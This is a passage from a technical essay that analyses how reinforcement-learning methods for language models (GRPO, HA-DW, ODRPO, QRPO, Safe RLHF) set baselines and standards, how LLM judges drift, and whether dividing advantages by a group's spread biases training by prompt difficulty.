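That average is easy to work out. The baseline in each answer's advantage has two parts. The part that comes from the other answers has no effect on average, because it doesn't depend on the answer itself. The part that comes from the answer's own reward cancels 1/G of that reward. The average update from a group is therefore

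(G − 1) / G × (the update that the true advantages would give)

This holds for every value of p. Using the group's mean without dividing by the spread does not bias training against hard prompts, although the advantages in mixed groups make it look as if it would.

Yang and colleagues narrowed their claim accordingly. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the group-relative advantage "inherently biased" and said it systematically underestimates advantages on hard prompts. Even then, they acknowledged that restricting the analysis to mixed groups "does not alter the optimization trajectory". In a later version, they state in the proof that the average error is zero when silent groups are included, and in the conclusion they claim only a conditional bias within mixed groups. They are also more careful about graded rewards, where the size and direction of the effect depend on how the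 rewards are distributed and which groups the pipeline skips. If scores never tie exactly and the pipeline skips nothing, there are no silent groups and the effect disappears.

How a pipeline handles silent groups can still matter. Many large systems use dynamic sampling, which *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes as discarding a silent group and drawing another. Suppose the replacement comes from a new prompt drawn at random. A prompt with p = 0.1 then enters the training batch 57% as often as a prompt that always produces mixed groups, but when it enters, its average update is 1/0.57 times as large as it would be without dynamic sampling. The two effects cancel, so the balance between prompts stays the same, although the batch produces a larger total update.

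The limited experimental evidence fits this. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and with a version that replaced silent groups until the batch was full. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 71.2% with ordinary GRPO and 70.6% with replacement. Serious damage from training on mixed groups alone would probably have produced a bigger difference, but one comparison can't rule out a small effect.

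The balance does change if the pipeline keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. If it redraws the whole group of eight each time, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets 1.76 times its normal weight, and one with p = 0.01 gets about 13 times. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) refines this approach by sampling each prompt in rounds until it has both right and wrong answers or reaches a limit such as 128 answers, and then selecting a smaller group for the update. Its subtitle refers to "non-linear RL objectives", and redrawing produces one because training no longer maximizes the average success rate, and progress on hard prompts counts for more. This changes the goal of training rather than correcting its statistics, though a developer may well want that.

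### Weighting answers by past difficulty

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, or HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate, which it updates after every batch. The update is faster when the estimate has recently been changing a lot. HA-DW then compares each group's share of correct answers with the running estimate and multiplies every advantage in the group by

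weight = scale × e^(±|group's share − running estimate|)

The exponent is positive for correct answers in groups that did worse than the running estimate, and for wrong answers in groups that did better. Otherwise it is negative. HA-DW thus strengthens the signal from surprising results (correct answers on hard prompts and wrong answers on easy ones) and weakens the signal from expected results.

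If the running estimate is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct (0.125), the difference is 0.375. With the scale of 1.3 that Yang and colleagues chose, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.89 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.89.

The method improved results on every model they tried. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose as follows:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
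|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 27.1% |

HA-DW also helped when added to GSPO and DAPO, two variants of GRPO. Across the nine combinations of model and method, mathematics scores rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and scores on two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. In five repeated runs with the 4B model, scores on every mathematics benchmark improved by more than the usual variation between runs. HA-DW still led by 48.0% to 46.5% with the same total number of generated tokens, so longer answers don't explain all of the gain.

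It is much less clear that HA-DW works by removing bias. Sampling more answers reduces the bias directly. At p = 0.1, going from eight to sixteen answers reduces the baseline's average error in mixed groups from 0.076 to 0.023. Yet for the 4B model, the same change raised GRPO's average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%. HA-DW gained more than four times as much with eight answers, so most of its gain probably comes from something other than removing bias.

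The effect of the scale is also hard to explain. HA-DW reached 47.4% with a scale of 1 and 48.7% with a scale of 1.3. More than half of the 2.2-point gain thus came from multiplying every advantage by the same number, which does not correct for difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which should have cancelled most of this multiplier's effect. They compared seven scales on the same five benchmarks used for the main results, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of seven. Training plain GRPO with all its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would be a useful check.

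The best scale for training also seems to differ from the best scale for correcting the advantages. In the example with p = 0.1 and a running estimate of 0.5, a scale of about 0.84 would bring both averages in mixed groups close to their true values, 0.9 for correct answers and −0.105 for wrong ones. A scale of 1.3 gives correct answers 1.39, well above the true 0.9. But in the experiments, a scale of 0.8 reached only 47.2%. (This is one prompt difficulty and one running estimate, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

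The history matters less than the name suggests. When Yang and colleagues replaced the running estimate with a constant of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, average accuracy was still between 47.8% and 48.1%.

### What one group reveals about a prompt

There is a deeper problem with correcting a single group. The theorem describes the groups that a known success rate would produce, but a developer has to infer an unknown success rate from one group.

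Suppose one answer in eight is correct. If all success rates are equally common among the prompts, the best estimate of this prompt's rate is (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2, which is higher than the observed 0.125 because many groups with a single correct answer come from moderately hard prompts whose answers happened to be worse than usual. The correct answer's true advantage is then about 0.8, slightly less than the 0.875 calculated from the group's mean, whereas HA-DW would increase the calculated advantage.

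An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. From each of two mathematics datasets, they took 50 prompts for which exactly one of the model's eight answers had been correct, and sampled 128 more answers to each. If the group's mean had been too high, fewer than 16 of the 128 would be correct. That was true of 24 prompts in one dataset and 15 in the other. The remaining 26 and 35 prompts had success rates of at least one in eight, so the mean was not too high for most prompts. The researchers present the 24 and 15 as evidence that the correct answer's advantage is underestimated. This is true for those prompts, but the results don't support raising the advantage in every such group.

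Shrinkage methods start from the observed group. *EBPO* (2026) moves the group's mean part of the way toward the overall success rate, and *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) develops a similar baseline for right-or-wrong rewards. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a shrinkage baseline has a lower expected squared error than a leave-one-out baseline and does not bias the gradient. If the overall success rate is 0.5, shrinkage raises the baseline of a group with one correct answer, which lowers that answer's advantage.

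HA-DW and shrinkage therefore push the correct answer's advantage in opposite directions. HA-DW is easier to understand as a deliberate emphasis on surprising results. In the example with one correct answer in eight, it multiplies the prompt's influence on training by about 1.36, before the scale is applied. A prompt with seven correct answers in eight gets the same boost, because its one wrong answer counts for more. This may be a good way to train a model, but the case for it has to rest on the benchmark results, not the proof of bias.

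The emphasis is risky when the checker makes mistakes. If a model solves a prompt 2% of the time and the checker passes 2% of wrong answers, about half of the answers marked correct are wrong, and HA-DW amplifies those too. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by flipping the rewards on some hard prompts during training. GRPO fell to 43.5% and HA-DW to 44.1%, so HA-DW's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

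### Wrong signs in small groups

The discussion so far has concerned the size of an advantage, not its sign. With right-or-wrong rewards, the sign can't be wrong, because a correct answer never scores below its group's mean and a wrong answer never scores above it. With graded rewards, the sign can be wrong, because an answer that is better than the model's usual work gets a negative advantage whenever the rest of its group is better still.

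Suppose the model's scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, and one answer is half a standard deviation above the model's true average. Its advantage should be positive, but it comes out negative 31% of the time in a group of two, 19% in a group of four, and 9% in a group of eight. For an answer a full standard deviation above average, the sign is wrong 16% of the time in a group of two and 0.4% in a group of eight.

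Leave-one-out can't fix any of these errors, because it only multiplies each advantage by a positive number, which never changes the sign. The errors come from noise in the baseline. Leave-one-out advantages have twice the variance of true advantages in a group of two, and 14% more in a group of eight. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that as groups grow, the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate eventually matches that of an idealized "oracle" estimator. Sampling more answers is therefore a remedy for wrong signs, but it takes much more compute.

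A simpler proposal is to use the group's median as the baseline instead of its mean. Like ranks, the median is less sensitive to extreme scores. In the earlier group of 1, 2, 3 and 20, the median is 2.5, so the answer scoring 3 gets a positive advantage instead of a negative one. This is an improvement if the 20 is a judge's mistake. But if the model really does score 20 on a quarter of its attempts, then 3 is below its expected reward, and the positive advantage has the wrong sign. Even without extreme scores, the median is a noisier estimate of the center than the mean when scores follow a bell curve.

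When rewards are either 0 or 1, the median of an odd-sized group is also 0 or 1. If three of nine answers are correct, the median is 0, so correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Training can still work, because making correct answers more likely makes wrong ones less likely. But the six wrong answers get a neutral label because most of the group was wrong, so a monitor trained on these labels would never learn that those answers were bad.

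### When the judge is noisy

Even a perfect baseline would leave errors in the scores themselves. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how much one judge's scores vary. They had a model write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and had a second model, Qwen3-30B, rate every answer 16 times from 1 to 10. They computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 sets of ratings put the eight answers in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

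The median was 0.614, and the researchers suggest that stable training needs at least 0.9. In the worst cases, the ratings of a single answer had a standard deviation of about 4.5, which means the scores fell near both ends of the scale. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since eight equally good answers have no correct order, but swings that large can't all come from answers of nearly equal quality.

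When labels are relative, an error in one score affects the labels of the whole group. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their group-normalized advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the judge mistakenly gives the first answer a 1, the mean falls and the spread grows. The best answer's advantage drops to +0.81, and the two middle answers get +0.45 each, so training now reinforces them even though they are only average.

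Patel and colleagues' method splits each score into yes-or-no questions about whether it is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. It computes a group-normalized advantage for each question and adds them up. A question that all the answers pass, or all fail, contributes nothing.

Splitting the score helps only if the questions are weighted unequally. In the group with the mistaken 1, each question that divides the answers divides them three to one, so with equal weights the sums are exactly proportional to GRPO's advantages. The better-performing of the two weighting schemes gives more weight to questions that about half the group passes and to higher scores, and less to questions below the group's median score. Most of the questions that the mistaken 1 creates are far below the median of 7, so each middle answer's advantage is about a quarter of the best answer's, instead of more than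 half.

The training gains were small. Patel and colleagues' method raised the average score across three benchmarks, covering factual grounding, chat and instruction following, by 1.2% to 2.5% relative to GRPO, or roughly 0.6 to 1.2 points. The paper's headline gains of 14.8% and 7.5% are each for a single benchmark and are measured against MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its spread.

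They also tried reducing the noise by collecting several ratings for each answer and using the most common one. With MaxRL, going from one rating to sixteen raised the win rate on the chat benchmark from 53.2% to 54.6%, while the new method reached about 57% with a single rating. As with HA-DW, addressing the stated problem directly helped less than the proposed correction. The most common rating is a crude summary, and an average might have done better. Still, much of the new method's gain may come from the extra weight on high scores rather than from resistance to noise.

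Repeated ratings can't remove a bias that all sixteen share, such as a preference for assertive answers. Kendall's W could then be close to 1 even though the group's labels would be consistently wrong.

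## The case for a fixed standard

Even a perfect baseline would show only how an answer compares with the model's usual work on a prompt. If the usual work is unacceptable, an answer can beat the baseline and still be unacceptable. Supporters of a fixed standard conclude that better estimates can't solve this problem. More comparisons make the ranking of answers and the gaps between them more accurate, but they can't establish which answers are acceptable.

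### What comparisons leave undetermined

As the first section showed, Bradley-Terry preferences determine only the differences between strengths. Preference data normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so they also don't determine how rewards compare across prompts. Adding 10 to the reward of every medical answer and subtracting 10 from the reward of every coding answer would not change any preference probability. A cutoff at zero might then pass every medical answer and fail every coding answer. Real reward models are less arbitrary, because one network scores all the prompts and tends to give similar texts similar scores. But that regularity comes from how the network generalizes, and we can't confirm from the preferences that it is right.

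The problem gets worse if the model also has to represent disagreement between raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a reward model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which is larger when opinions of the answer vary more. The chance that A beats B is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fang and colleagues prove that preferences leave both the level and the scale open. If two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the first wins 76% of the time. It also wins 76% of the time if the means are −30 and −40 and the standard deviations are 10.

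Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for single answers, which record whether an answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the bell curve that match the chances of a yes. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 69% of raters put an answer above the first and 31% above the second. Then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 84% and 16%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.5, because the raters agree more. A simple verdict needs only one threshold, since the mean is above τ₁ exactly when more than half of the raters say yes.

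Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues made their own. They scored the answers with an external reward model or a judge and set the two thresholds at percentiles of the training scores. On four datasets whose raters disagreed, the method outperformed the alternatives they tried. However, scoring above a threshold only means scoring higher than a certain share of the training answers. Like California's passing score, the threshold stays fixed once set, but nobody checked that the answers above it were good enough.

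### How often the missing information matters

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between preference and safety. On an evaluation platform called MOOVE, clinicians read two anonymous answers to a medical question, chose the better one, and rated both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A negative rating means the answer was unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. The analysis covers 5,168 comparisons, although some lack ratings on the last two criteria below.

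| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for clinical safety, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. When the two harmlessness ratings differed, the clinician had preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, so the order was usually right. The same person gave the preference and the ratings, which may have made them agree more often. But when the ratings tie, the preference doesn't show whether both answers are harmless or both are dangerous.

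GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for the second-ranked model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clinicians did not test every model on the same cases, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But a developer who had only the ranking would not know how many of the top model's harmlessness ratings were negative.

### Letting people reject every answer

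The most direct remedy is to give the labeller another option. In Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, the labeller can choose one of the answers or reject them all. The method treats rejection as one more competitor, with a fixed reward of zero, and sets

P(choose answer i) = e^(R(i)) / (1 + the sum of e^(R) over all the answers)

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, the rejection option. Dividing the chance of choosing an answer by the chance of rejecting everything, and taking the logarithm, gives that answer's reward:

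R(i) = log(P(choose i) / P(reject all))

A positive reward means that labellers would rather have the answer than nothing. In this made-up example, the same two options lead to very different verdicts on two prompts:

| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 50% | 20% | 30% | +0.51 | −0.41 |
| Second prompt | 10% | 4% | 86% | −2.15 | −3.07 |

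On each prompt, 71% of the labellers who choose an answer choose A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those choices alone would produce the same preference for A on both prompts, although A is acceptable on the first and far from acceptable on the second.

The zero represents the labellers' tolerance for that prompt, which may be lower for a factual question than for a poem. The zero also depends on keeping the rejections in their natural proportion. If a developer discards half of them to balance the data, every reward rises by log 2, or 0.69. Answer B on the first prompt would move from −0.41 to +0.29 and become "acceptable" even though people's opinion of it had not changed.

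Some datasets discard information about which answers are acceptable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators answer "Neither response is valid", then removed every sample with even one such vote. This is reasonable for training a model to rank responses, but the removed samples could have helped establish the minimum standard for an acceptable answer.

Rho and Lee tested their reward model on best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. A small language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, with random noise added to its scores, stood in for the human labeller.

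Even with a fixed zero, some unacceptable answers received positive estimated rewards. Their number rose from 104 to 210 as N rose from 1 to 32, although the average quality of the chosen answers improved. The highest of 32 noisy estimates is often high by luck, particularly on prompts where nearly all the answers are bad.

Their correction raises the cutoff as N grows. Let F(t) be the share of answers to hard prompts whose estimated reward is at most t. The new cutoff t solves

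F(t)^N = F(0)

If 90% of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the cutoff for the best of 16 must be at about the 99.3rd percentile. Using two rounds of 16 answers and the higher cutoffs reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also reduced the share of acceptable answers that passed from 95.4% to 65.7%. Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the mean reward dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466, but users would probably disagree if a service withheld a third of its good answers.

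The experiment used one easy criterion and no human labellers. It also didn't include a reward model trained without the rejection option, so it shows how to use a zero point better than it shows how much the zero point helps.

### A safety score with a zero

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, separates safety from helpfulness. It trains a reward model on which answer is more helpful and a cost model on which answer is more harmful. The cost model also learns from labels that call each answer safe or unsafe. A cost above zero means unsafe, and training maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit. For each pair, the cost model's loss is

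log(1 + e^(−(cost of the more harmful answer − cost of the less harmful one))) + a label term for each answer

The label term is log(1 + e^cost) for a safe answer and log(1 + e^(−cost)) for an unsafe one. The first part of the loss orders the answers, and the label terms are supposed to keep the costs of safe answers below zero.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that ordering can win this contest. Their toy example has two answers, both labelled safe. The safer one has a cost of −0.9, which the example holds fixed, and the other has an unknown cost C. Each comparison pushes C up, because the second answer is the more harmful of the two, and each safe label pushes it down. With N comparisons and K labels, the two forces balance when

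1 / (1 + e^(−C)) = (N / K) × 1 / (1 + e^(C + 0.9))

Pandit and colleagues point out that K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of labels. Five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. In that case the solution is C ≈ 0.12, and the cost model classifies a safe answer as unsafe. With ten answers, C rises to about 0.81.

The example proves less than claimed. It assigns all ten comparisons to one pair, although five answers form ten different pairs. It also holds the safer answer's cost at −0.9. If training can move both costs, values of −6 and −3 satisfy both the ranking and the labels almost perfectly, so the two don't conflict. The label count is questionable too, because the Safe RLHF loss has a label term for each answer in every comparison. Labels for the second answer then grow as fast as its comparisons, N/K is 1, and C settles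 at −0.45, which is safely negative. Ranking can therefore overpower safety labels if a pipeline gives the labels too little weight, but the example doesn't show that Safe RLHF does so.

Tests on real answers are more worrying. In one, the question was how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the reply recommended only calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model gave the reply +0.80, well into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues attribute the score to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lockpick", so ranking pressure may not have contributed. Whatever the cause, a zero that separates safe from unsafe in principle may not do so in a trained model.

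Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels and agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. It has different weaknesses. The training set has only 2,500 examples, and the labels don't distinguish mild from severe harm. They also mark any information that someone could misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

### Measuring against a frozen model

Another approach keeps the comparison but holds the comparison group constant. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), a frozen copy of the starting model writes a set of reference answers to each prompt before training begins, and a reward model scores them. A new answer's quantile reward is the share of reference answers that score no higher than it does.

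Suppose ten reference answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. An answer scoring 0.6, like the one that changed sign between batches in the first section, gets a quantile reward of 0.9. It gets the same reward throughout training because the reference answers stay the same.

QRPO then gives every answer its own target:

log(new probability / reference probability) = quantile / β − log Z

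Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Z is normally impossible to compute, since it involves every answer the model could write. Methods that learn from pairs, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), subtract one answer's equation from the other's so that Z cancels. QRPO doesn't need a pair, because it can calculate Z. If the rewards rarely tie, the reference model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

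With β = 0.1, log Z is about 7.7, and the break-even point is a quantile of 0.77. An answer at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and an answer at the median about one-fifteenth as likely. Two answers at the 95th and 90th percentiles both become more likely, while two at the 30th and 20th both become less likely. A method based on pairs must treat one answer as the loser even when both are better than what the model usually writes.

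On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model had an average pass rate of 20.9% before this training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues also found that QRPO produced less bias toward long answers than DPO did. REBEL, a method that learns from differences between rewards, also produced less of this bias than DPO. The lower bias therefore seems to come from keeping the reward values instead of reducing them to preferences, and not from scoring each answer separately.

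QRPO's label is absolute in the sense used here, because nothing in the current batch can change it. But it compares each answer with the old model's answers to the same prompt. A slightly better wrong answer gets a perfect 1.0 if all ten reference answers are wrong, while an excellent answer can get 0.2 if all ten are excellent. The label can also fail to distinguish among the best answers. In the example above, every answer scoring 0.8 or more gets 1.0, so a model that has clearly improved on its starting point needs many more reference answers or a new reference model. Freezing the comparison group prevents drift, but someone still has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer.

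### Fixed standards drift too

The main objection to all these remedies is that a fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee a fixed standard. A developer can keep the pass mark at 4 out of 5 for a year, but if the judge's scores change, so do the verdicts. (Numerical alarm thresholds have a related problem when the mix of cases changes.)

The simplest way for the standard to change is for the developer to replace the judge. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures a model's criterion, meaning how readily it answers yes, separately from its ability to tell cases apart. Of the 21 models whose criterion the study could measure well, 18 answered yes less often than the stated rule warranted. The criterion depended more on the particular model than on its size, and it did not consistently predict how cautious the same model would be on other benchmarks. A developer who switches judges may therefore get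 a different standard even if the instructions stay the same.

Some judges have the opposite fault. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples after researchers gave them more context. The judges changed their verdicts more often on unfamiliar material. Such a judge may be very consistent, but a developer can't easily make it apply a standard other than the one it learned in training.

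**Scores the judge has already seen.** People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring, which is unrelated to the anchors discussed above. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with scores from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random previous score that was always below the pass mark.

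Seven of the eight judges lowered their scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B's average barely changed (−0.03). The wording about revisions and attempts changed along with the score, so the score may not explain the whole effect. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one text, the size of the previous score made almost no difference when one was present.

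Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in a system that checks marketing messages for compliance. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's mistakes when the prompt contained no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it included the classifier's wrong label. A warning to ignore the earlier information helped with compliance labels but not with numerical scores, and step-by-step reasoning made the shift in scores larger. The reliable solution is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. A relative label would stay the same despite the shift only if every answer in the batch came with the same kind of note and the judgments all shifted by a similar amount.

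Human raters also change their criterion when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukemia. Half of the images showed such cells at first, and later only 20% did. They measured each person's criterion on a scale where zero is neutral and positive values mean reluctance to call a cell abnormal.

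When participants learned after each image whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. In the study's fitted model, the average criterion rose from about zero to 0.55 among novices and to 0.27 among medical professionals. With that change, a typical novice catches about 40% of the abnormal cells instead of 64%, and a typical professional catches roughly 70% instead of 77%.

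Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. But other experiments have found a shift in the opposite direction. Lyu and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which participants sorted dots into blue and not blue without feedback. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the purplish ones blue. They similarly judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening and more of the ambiguous research proposals to be unethical. The effect seems strongest where there is no clear definition to fall back on, and many judgments about AI outputs lack one. A team that reviews a steadily improving model could therefore become more lenient or more severe, depending partly on what feedback it gets.

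Language models show something similar within a single prompt. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well three small open models detect sentences containing hate speech, offensive language or toxic content. When Llama 3 8B judged sentences one at a time, it flagged 71% of a hate-speech dataset in which only 38% of the sentences were hateful. It caught 89% of the hateful ones, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

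The researchers then put many sentences into one numbered list and asked the model which were harmful. The share it flagged moved closer to the true share, but the model missed more of the harmful sentences, especially when these were rare. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not which ones. A model told to apply a fixed definition can therefore produce partly relative labels if it judges the whole batch in one prompt. Judging each item in a separate prompt prevents this, although the standard may still be too strict, as it was here.

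### Whether a scored example keeps a judge steady

One way to meet the objection is to show the judge a reference answer and its score, so that the scale means the same thing each time. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and was counted as correct if it gave the best answer the highest score.

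Accuracy was 71.7% without a reference example, 73.8% with a poor answer as the example, and 72.4% with either a good answer or an example from an unrelated category. These gains are about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and they disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one.

The test can't settle whether reference examples reduce drift, because it measures only which answer scores highest. If an example lowered all four scores by two points, accuracy would stay the same, but many answers would fall below a fixed pass mark. The judge also produced the reference score itself, in a single call, so an unusually harsh or generous score could pull later scores in the same direction, the same effect Kapetanovic and colleagues found with earlier scores.

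A better test would use a fixed set of acceptable and unacceptable answers whose labels people have already agreed on. The developer would rerun the judge on them after every change of model or prompt, and at regular intervals in between, and count the changed verdicts. The answers would need to be close to the pass mark, because a judge can drift a long way before it misjudges an obvious case.

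## Does dividing by the group's spread correct for difficulty or distort it?

Even if a judge or checker never drifts, a developer still has to decide how much each verdict should count in training. GRPO sets this weight by dividing every advantage by the group's spread. The division can't change an advantage's sign, because the spread is never negative, but it does change how strongly each group affects the model. Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether this is a sensible adjustment for difficulty or a distortion.

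### What happens inside one group

Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and k answers in a group of G are correct. The spread is then √(k(G − k)) / G, and the group-normalized advantages are

correct answer: √((G − k) / k)

wrong answer: −√(k / (G − k))

In a group of eight, a correct answer gets +2.65 if it is the only one, but +0.38 if six others are also correct. Both answers passed the same check, so the difference reflects only how rare success was in each group.

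| Correct answers out of 8 | Spread | Correct answer's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage | Group's total push, with division | Group's total push, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 87% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 66% | 44% |

The last two columns compare each group with an evenly split one. They come from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for right-or-wrong rewards. A group's update moves the model away from its wrong answers and towards its correct ones. Each of the k correct answers has an advantage of (G − k) / (G × spread). Averaged over the whole group, their combined weight is k(G − k) / (G² × spread), which equals the spread itself. So

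update with division = spread × (average direction of correct answers − average direction of wrong answers)

update without division = spread² × (the same difference)

An evenly split group therefore pushes hardest under either rule. A lone success gets a large advantage, but only one answer in eight receives it. The division narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups without closing it. (The percentages assume that the difference in directions is about equally large in each group.)

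### The charge of difficulty bias

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed dropping the division and called their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They argued that questions the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, have a small spread, so dividing by it gives them extra weight, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". They noted that normalizing advantages is an old technique in reinforcement learning, but that developers usually compute the spread over a whole batch, which scales every question alike.

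The extra weight changes what training maximizes. Without the division, training raises the average success rate, and a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. With the division and very large groups, training instead raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small gain in p then has a weight of

1 / √(p(1 − p))

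Dividing by the group's spread multiplies a prompt's weight by 2 if the model solves it half the time and by about 4.6 if the model solves it 5% of the time. Raising the solve rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the objective, as does raising it from 90% to 95%, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. A developer who wants to emphasize hard prompts therefore gives the same emphasis to nearly solved ones, whether or not that is useful.

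Small groups weaken the effect a good deal. A prompt with a 5% success rate gives a silent group of eight 66% of the time, and dividing can't amplify an advantage of zero. Here is that prompt's average push as a share of the push from a prompt with a 50% success rate, calculated from the identity:

| Rule | Push of the 5% prompt relative to the 50% prompt |
|---|---|
| No division, any group size | 19% |
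| Division, groups of 8 | 25% |
| Division, very large groups | 44% |

Bay and Yearick found the same pattern with realistic difficulties. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, with success rates based on 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. In very large groups, the division would raise extreme prompts' share of the total push from 13.9% to 24.7%, counting prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% as extreme. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it. The division does favor extreme prompts, but the bias is modest at the group sizes many developers use.

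Dr. GRPO's results don't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread either, because the method also dropped GRPO's division of each answer's loss by the answer's length. Dividing by length penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, so a model can reduce the penalty by padding its wrong answers. Removing that division explains why wrong answers stopped growing longer during training. Liu and colleagues also reached 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a 7-billion-parameter model, but that score doesn't show how much the change to the spread contributed.

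### The defence: a step size for each prompt

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing by the spread is useful. An optimizer moves a model's parameters along the slope of its objective. The slope changes as the parameters move, and the faster it changes (the higher the curvature), the shorter a safe step has to be. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). This limit is highest at p = 0.5 and lowest on very easy and very hard prompts, where larger steps are safe. Dividing by the spread lengthens the steps on those prompts.

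Their guarantee on how fast training converges is better with the division than without it if

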